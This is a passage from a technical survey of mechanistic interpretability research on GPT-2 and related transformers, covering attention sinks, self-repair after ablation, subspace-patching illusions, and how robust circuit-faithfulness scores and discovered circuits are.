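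Gurnee and colleagues looked for single MLP neurons that do the latter. They used one of five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random seeds, and scored each pair of a neuron and a head by

$$h = \hat w_{\text{out}}\, W_Q\, k_{\text{first}}^\top ,$$

where $\hat w_{\text{out}}$ is the direction the neuron writes, scaled to length 1, and $k_{\text{first}}$ is the head's key at the first token. A positive score means that when the neuron is active, the head should attend more to the first token and write less.

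They tested neuron 3594 in layer 4 on Head 5.0 of GPT-2 medium. At tokens where the neuron was active, they removed only its contribution from the head's input. Attention to the first token fell and the norm of the head's output increased, as expected from the score. They call 3594 an attention deactivation neuron and show five more examples of neurons that reduce or increase a head's output. This is good evidence that one neuron can control the size of a head's output, but the examples are few and all come from GPT-2 medium. It remains to be tested whether GPT-2 small has similar neurons, although the same score would take little compute to calculate for all of its neurons.

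Franco and Crovella traced signals with ACC and use the term "control signals" for those that direct heads to the sink instead of to a token with relevant content. On the prompts about Mary and John, GPT-2's control signals were on the source side, in what earlier components had written at the first token. In Gemma-2 2B, they were on the destination side.

The GPT-2 result matches the source-only term that Ran-Milo and colleagues found by a different method. Gemma-2 has no query bias, so its heads cannot produce that term in the same way. The constant part of the query must instead come from the attending tokens, which may be why the signals appear in them. The evidence comes from one task, and repeating the analysis on ordinary text with ACC++, the more precise method that Franco and colleagues introduced later, would show whether the difference between the models holds.

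### Why other models need other circuits

Many models with no query bias have strong sinks, as do transformers without MLPs and transformers without any positional embeddings. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that GPT-2's circuit cannot explain attention sinks in general, and that a model trained without one of the circuit's parts may still form a sink by other means.

The causal mask distinguishes the first token from the rest in these other models. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can attend to the first, but the first can attend only to itself. Its residual stream therefore receives no information from other tokens. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) found that later heads read this isolated vector in three architectures with rotary position embeddings. These embeddings encode only the distance between two tokens, so they do not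 mark the first position directly.

GPT-2 small has the same mask, but the mask alone does not maintain its sink. Replacing the first positional embedding with the second removes the sink, even though the mask is unchanged. A GPT-2 trained without positional embeddings might have learned to use the mask instead.

Sinks do not always depend on position. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that in the translation model NLLB-200, attention collects on language tags and punctuation wherever they occur. Llama-2's sink, however, resembles GPT-2's. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that attention to the first token jumps at about layer 2, the same layer where that token's vector suddenly becomes very long.

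### What the sink may be for

Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to read still has to attend to some token. The most common explanation for the sink is that it lets such a head switch off. GPT-2's short value vectors at the first token fit this explanation well, as do the neurons that reduce heads' output.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, give a reason why switching off is useful. Every layer of attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing would make their vectors hard to tell apart. A head that attends to a nearly empty token adds no mixing. Sun and colleagues emphasise instead that the sink's value is not quite zero. In Llama-2 7B, the tokens with massive activations add nearly the same vector at every destination, which gives the layer a constant bias. The two explanations are compatible,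 since attending to a short constant vector can switch a head off while still adding a small bias.

Other accounts give the sink a more active role. In *Attention Sinks*, Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025) propose that a sink catches the attention of a group of tokens and tags them with a shared feature, which later layers can use to treat them as a group. In *What Are You Sinking?*, Ruscio and colleagues (2025) describe sinks as fixed reference points that anchor the model's representations, like the origin of a coordinate system.

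Sinks that look alike on an attention map can also have different functions. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks that do nothing from sinks that broadcast content to many tokens. When the researchers replaced one broadcasting sink's value with the value from another text, the outputs at all the receiving tokens changed, and over 99.99% of the change was common to all of them. The same replacement should have almost no effect for a sink that does nothing.

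GPT-2 small's first token is unlikely to broadcast information, because the causal mask keeps it from containing any information about the rest of the text, and LayerNorm suppresses most of the information it contains about itself. Tagging is harder to rule out, since a constant vector could serve as a tag if only some tokens received it. Replacing the first token's values with their average over many texts would test for broadcasting but not for tagging, because the average would preserve the tag. Testing for tagging would require removing the constant vector from some destinations and not others, then checking whether later heads process those tokens differently.

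## Where the methods mislead or disagree

Much of the evidence about GPT-2's attention comes from removing a component, editing one direction, or keeping only a few directions. Several studies have tested these procedures and found cases where a clear result supports the wrong conclusion.

### Self-repair

Removing a head measures its total effect on the answer, while multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix measures its direct effect, the amount it adds to the right token's logit by itself. The total effect should usually be at least as large, because removing the head also disrupts later components that use its output.

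In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in most layers of DeepMind's 32-layer Chinchilla 7B. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often added more to the same token's logit, and late MLPs, which had been lowering that logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

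Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused the backup behaviour in GPT-2's names circuit. Chinchilla 7B shows self-repair despite being trained without dropout, so the effect can arise without it. Dropout may still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2.

Self-repair can hide an important head. For example, suppose Head A adds 2.0 to the logit for "Mary", Head B copies "Mary" only if A has not, and Head C cancels half of whatever A and B have written.

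| Contribution to "Mary" | Intact model | Head A removed |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 |
| Head B | 0 | 1.6 |
| Head C | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Removing A lowers the logit by only 0.2, a tenth of A's direct effect. An unrelated head that adds 0.3 would rank above A if nothing compensated for its removal. Removing A and B together lowers the logit by 1.0, and removing A while holding B and C at their original outputs lowers it by 2.0. All these numbers are correct, but only the last measures what A itself adds to the logit.

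### Single heads and LayerNorm

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual heads in several models, including GPT-2 small, on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

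Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied so much between tokens that no single percentage describes it. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

Part of the repair came from LayerNorm, which no other component has to trigger. Removing a head usually shortens the final residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that is left. If $S$ is the scale before removal and $S'$ the scale after it, a head with nothing downstream except LayerNorm changes the logit by

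$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's effect.

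The first term is proportional to the quantity being measured. The average logit difference in the names task is 3.56, so it would recover only about 0.07 from the same change in scale. This is another reason to prefer logit differences to single logits.

The result also depends on the type of ablation. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the LayerNorm scale shrank on 91% of the tokens tested with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They estimate LayerNorm's contribution to self-repair at around 30%, but describe this in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. For the head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a repair of 0.3, LayerNorm would contribute 0.15 by the first description and 0.09 by the second. They treat the 30% as a rough figure.

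Some of the remaining repair came from MLP neurons that had been cancelling the head's output and stopped when that output was removed. A few neurons could do much of this repair on any one token, but which neurons did so varied from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, each neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on at most 16% of tokens. Researchers therefore can't identify a few backup neurons once and freeze them in every experiment.

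### What self-repair does to a trace

Rushing and Nanda think circuit searches can often tolerate partial repair. A few components matter far more than the rest, so halving their scores rarely removes them from the circuit. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be removed, especially if some are repaired more than others. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing LayerNorm, using path patching, or avoiding zero ablation.

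Self-repair is also different from redundancy. Rushing and Nanda say, without a systematic test, that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired. This is compatible with the finding that removing Head 4.11 hardly affects copying, because another previous-token head may already supply the same signal in the intact model and continue to do so without changing its output. Checking whether any other component's output changes after the removal would distinguish self-repair from redundancy. As Kadem and Zheng point out, ablation tests of importance often assume that components act independently, and either phenomenon breaks that assumption.

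In some newer models, later layers partly undo what earlier layers wrote, even when researchers haven't removed any components. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers wrote partly opposite vectors to the residual stream in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. The average cosine similarity between these vectors was about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction.

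In Llama 3, layers partly reverse the contribution of the layer before them. GPT-2 does not show this pattern. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the reason, since the Phi models, which also lack the pattern, use dropout in a similar way. A layer's direct effect may therefore be a better guide to its lasting contribution in GPT-2 than in Llama 3, although individual heads in GPT-2, such as Head 10.7, can still cancel earlier output.

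### Patching a direction the model does not use

Many tracing methods look for a single direction that carries a signal, then test it by changing only the activation along that direction. If $v$ is a unit vector, and $a$ and $b$ are a component's activations on two texts, patching $a$ into $b$ along $v$ gives

$$b' = b + \big(a\cdot v - b\cdot v\big)\,v .$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a subspace of a component's activations can change the model's answer even if the component normally plays no part in producing it.

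Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates. Later components read only the second, which is always zero. On the two texts, the activations are $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (-1, 0)$, which differ only in the first coordinate. Replacing all of $b$ with $a$ therefore doesn't change the answer, and neither does patching either coordinate separately.

Now patch along the diagonal, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. The projections of $a$ and $b$ on $v$ are $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, so

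$$b' = (-1,0) + \sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0,1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it has on neither text, and later components respond to it. The difference between the texts came from the first coordinate, and the effect on the output came from the second. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

This can easily happen in an MLP layer. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in the space of neuron activations have no effect on the MLP's output.

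### The case in GPT-2's names task

Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that carries information to the name movers about which of the two names came first. They trained one direction in the neurons of the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, where the inhibition heads have already written their signal but the name movers have not yet read it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for the layer-8 MLP.

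The tests swapped the order of the first two names and patched activations from one version into the other to try to make the model output the repeated name. The test sentences used different names and templates from the training sentences. In the results below, removing more than 100% of the logit difference means the model preferred the repeated name on average.

| What the patch replaced | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
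|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching along the trained direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the logit difference, while patching the entire MLP slightly helped the right answer. Most of the direction's effect disappeared without its disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices. A successful patch along a trained direction is therefore weak evidence that the component carries the signal.

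The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects which name the name movers attend to. Makelov and colleagues calculated that second direction from attention scores, without training it on the model's answers, so the similarity supports a connection between the first direction and attention.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reproduced the main results but rejected the word "illusion". They first objected that the test for a disconnected part can reject a direction that everyone would accept.

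Makelov and colleagues illustrated the problem with a network that copies a number $x$ through three hidden units. The units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so the third unit carries the signal. If $x$ is 1, patching the third unit from a run with $x = 5$ correctly changes the output to 5. But the third unit's direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, includes a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which doesn't affect the output because the output weights cancel along it. Patching with the remaining part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, changes the output only to 1.8. The supposedly good direction therefore fails a test of whether its effect survives removing the disconnected part, since it keeps 20% of that effect.

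Wu and colleagues also objected to measuring success by the logit difference. If a patch lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. When patching the MLP changes only 4.2% of answers, they consider it a failure to find anything there. In their own experiments, patching along a trained direction changed about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

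The first objection is a good reason not to use the test by itself. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the labels in their toy network are arbitrary, because rotating the hidden units can swap the good and bad directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream. Patching the whole MLP in GPT-2 has no useful effect, which is the more persuasive evidence.

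The second objection is weaker, because counting changed answers can miss one of several contributors. Wu and colleagues changed 0% of answers when they trained a direction in any single head of layer 8, including Head 8.6, but several methods indicate that Head 8.6 sends part of the position signal. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because three components that each remove half of it could change the answer together but not alone.

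A GPT-2 head's query reads at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so a direction trained on the model's answers could have a large part that the head does not read. Tracing attention through the singular directions of the head's QK matrix avoids this problem, because the directions with nonzero singular values lie entirely within those 64 dimensions. However, an edit along one of them can still produce an activation that no real text would.

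### Simplified keys and queries

A head's keys and queries are easier to interpret if a few directions are enough to reproduce its attention. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether such simplifications still work on unfamiliar text. (This is a separate study from the one on rules for attention features.)

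The researchers first trained two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, to close brackets in strings such as "([]){}". The second-layer head attends to the most recent bracket that is still open. They collected this head's keys and queries on 1,000 training strings and simplified them in two ways. One method kept only the directions in which the vectors varied most, and the other replaced each vector with the centre of a cluster of similar vectors.

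A simplified model with four dimensions reproduced nearly all of the original model's predictions on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Training strings were nested at most 10 deep, and an eight-dimensional version failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep where the original succeeded. The main directions encoded coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the model needed on new strings.

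Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues forced the head to put all its attention on the highest-scoring token, the modified model did slightly better than the original on deeply nested strings. Leaving the small attention weights out of an explanation would have hidden the cause of some of the original model's errors.

The test was repeated with four-layer models trained on Java code, where one head behaved like an induction head. After that head's keys and queries were reduced from 64 dimensions to 16, the model still repeated earlier words in 75% of the cases the original got right on Java, but in as few as 61% on other programming languages. There was no such gap on Java code with deeper nesting, so unfamiliar text does not always expose the problem.

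These results don't apply directly to the singular directions of GPT-2's QK matrices, which come from the weights, not from a sample of text. But researchers still use particular texts to decide which directions to keep. Merullo and colleagues chose components that matter for selecting names, and those may not be enough to explain what the same heads do on other text.

Franco and Crovella found that few directions were needed on general text as well, but they selected the directions again for each case. Their result shows that each attention decision is simple, though the head could still use many directions overall. A harder test would choose the directions on one set of texts, keep them fixed, and check whether they reproduce the head's attention on a different set. Induction heads would be a good place to start because they must distinguish many possible tokens.

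### What a faithfulness score depends on

Wang and colleagues reported that their names circuit kept 87% of GPT-2's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit the same and changed how they tested it:

- **Edges instead of whole heads.** Removing connections outside the circuit, rather than the complete outputs of heads, raised the score. With connections restricted to particular tokens, the median was well above 100%.
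- **Resampling instead of averages.** Replacing outputs with those from a single other text lowered the score, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- **All tokens instead of selected ones.** Ignoring the circuit's token positions when choosing what to remove lowered it too.
- **More texts in the average.** With mean ablation, the score rose as the researchers averaged over more sentences.

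The score above 100% is especially a problem because this version tests the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it, as a set of connections at particular tokens. A circuit that scores higher than the full model has left out something that pushes the model away from the right answer.

The score also depends on whether averaging across prompts comes before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.05, or 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by reversing the order. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

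Such extremes reflect division by small numbers more than they reflect the circuit. But the ordinary variation was also large, and scores were consistently higher when the right name came second. A circuit can therefore match the model on average without matching it on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average. Wang and colleagues had searched for one kind of worst case by removing groups of heads that the circuit handled badly. Individual prompts are another kind.

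Some of the variation arises because different ablations define different tasks. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, whose correct circuit they could read from the code. One connection carried only the tokens' positions, which are the same in every text. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy. Three automated searches had appeared to make mistakes on such programs, but all recovered the correct circuit without error when the search and the answer key used the same ablation.

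### Unstable circuits

A circuit also depends on which prompts the researcher uses. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They created 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random, with replacement, from the original set, and ran the whole search on each. They also reworded prompts and varied the counterfactuals, the way of combining scores, and the gradient method, including edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

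In GPT-2 small, changing several settings at once produced many different circuits for the greater-than task, and no method consistently gave more similar circuits than the others. Similarity here is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, so two circuits of 100 edges with 80 in common score 80/120, or 0.67.

The gradient estimates cause only some of this instability. Méloux and colleagues also patched every edge exactly on the names task, and an edge's effect still varied widely from prompt to prompt. A cut-off can then turn small differences into large ones. If two edges score 0.101 and 0.099 and the cut-off is 0.100, a slightly different sample can reverse which one passes.

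One recommendation is to repeat the search on resampled data and report how much the circuit changes. This would show which edges are reliable, but not why the others vary. Some of the variation may come from the model itself. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses different signals for the two name orders, so an edge may have a large effect on half of the prompts and little on the rest.

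Circuits found for different prompts can differ without being rivals, which are competing explanations of the same prompt. Redundancy in the model can produce real rivals. If two heads are interchangeable, for example, ACDC removes the first one it tests and keeps the second, so the circuit depends on the testing order. Methods can also return different circuits because they define an explanation differently. On the names task in Gemma-2 2B, the older tracing method, ACC, returned an average of 7,086 edges per prompt, while ACC++ returned 215 that met its test for causing the attention. This gap does not mean that the model has two mechanisms, because the two methods use different stopping rules.

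### Different questions and real errors

Many apparent disagreements about GPT-2's heads come from comparing answers to three different questions: whether one head could affect another, what makes a head attend where it does, and what makes the model give its answer. Composition scores measure only whether one head could affect another, which is why the strong link from Head 8.3 to Head 9.9 can matter so little in the names task. Explaining a head's attention also doesn't necessarily explain the model's answer, since weakening Head 9.6's attention can improve that answer.

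Studies can also disagree because one measures a head's direct effect and another its total effect, or because they use different kinds of ablation.

It is wrong to dismiss a head because removing it has little effect, or a key because a saturated softmax makes its gradient small. It is also wrong to say that a component directs attention when it raises every token's score equally, or that an MLP carries a signal because a trained direction inside it can change the answer.

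At least one disagreement is factual. Ran-Milo and colleagues disagree with Dial about which MLP produces the large values behind GPT-2's attention sink.
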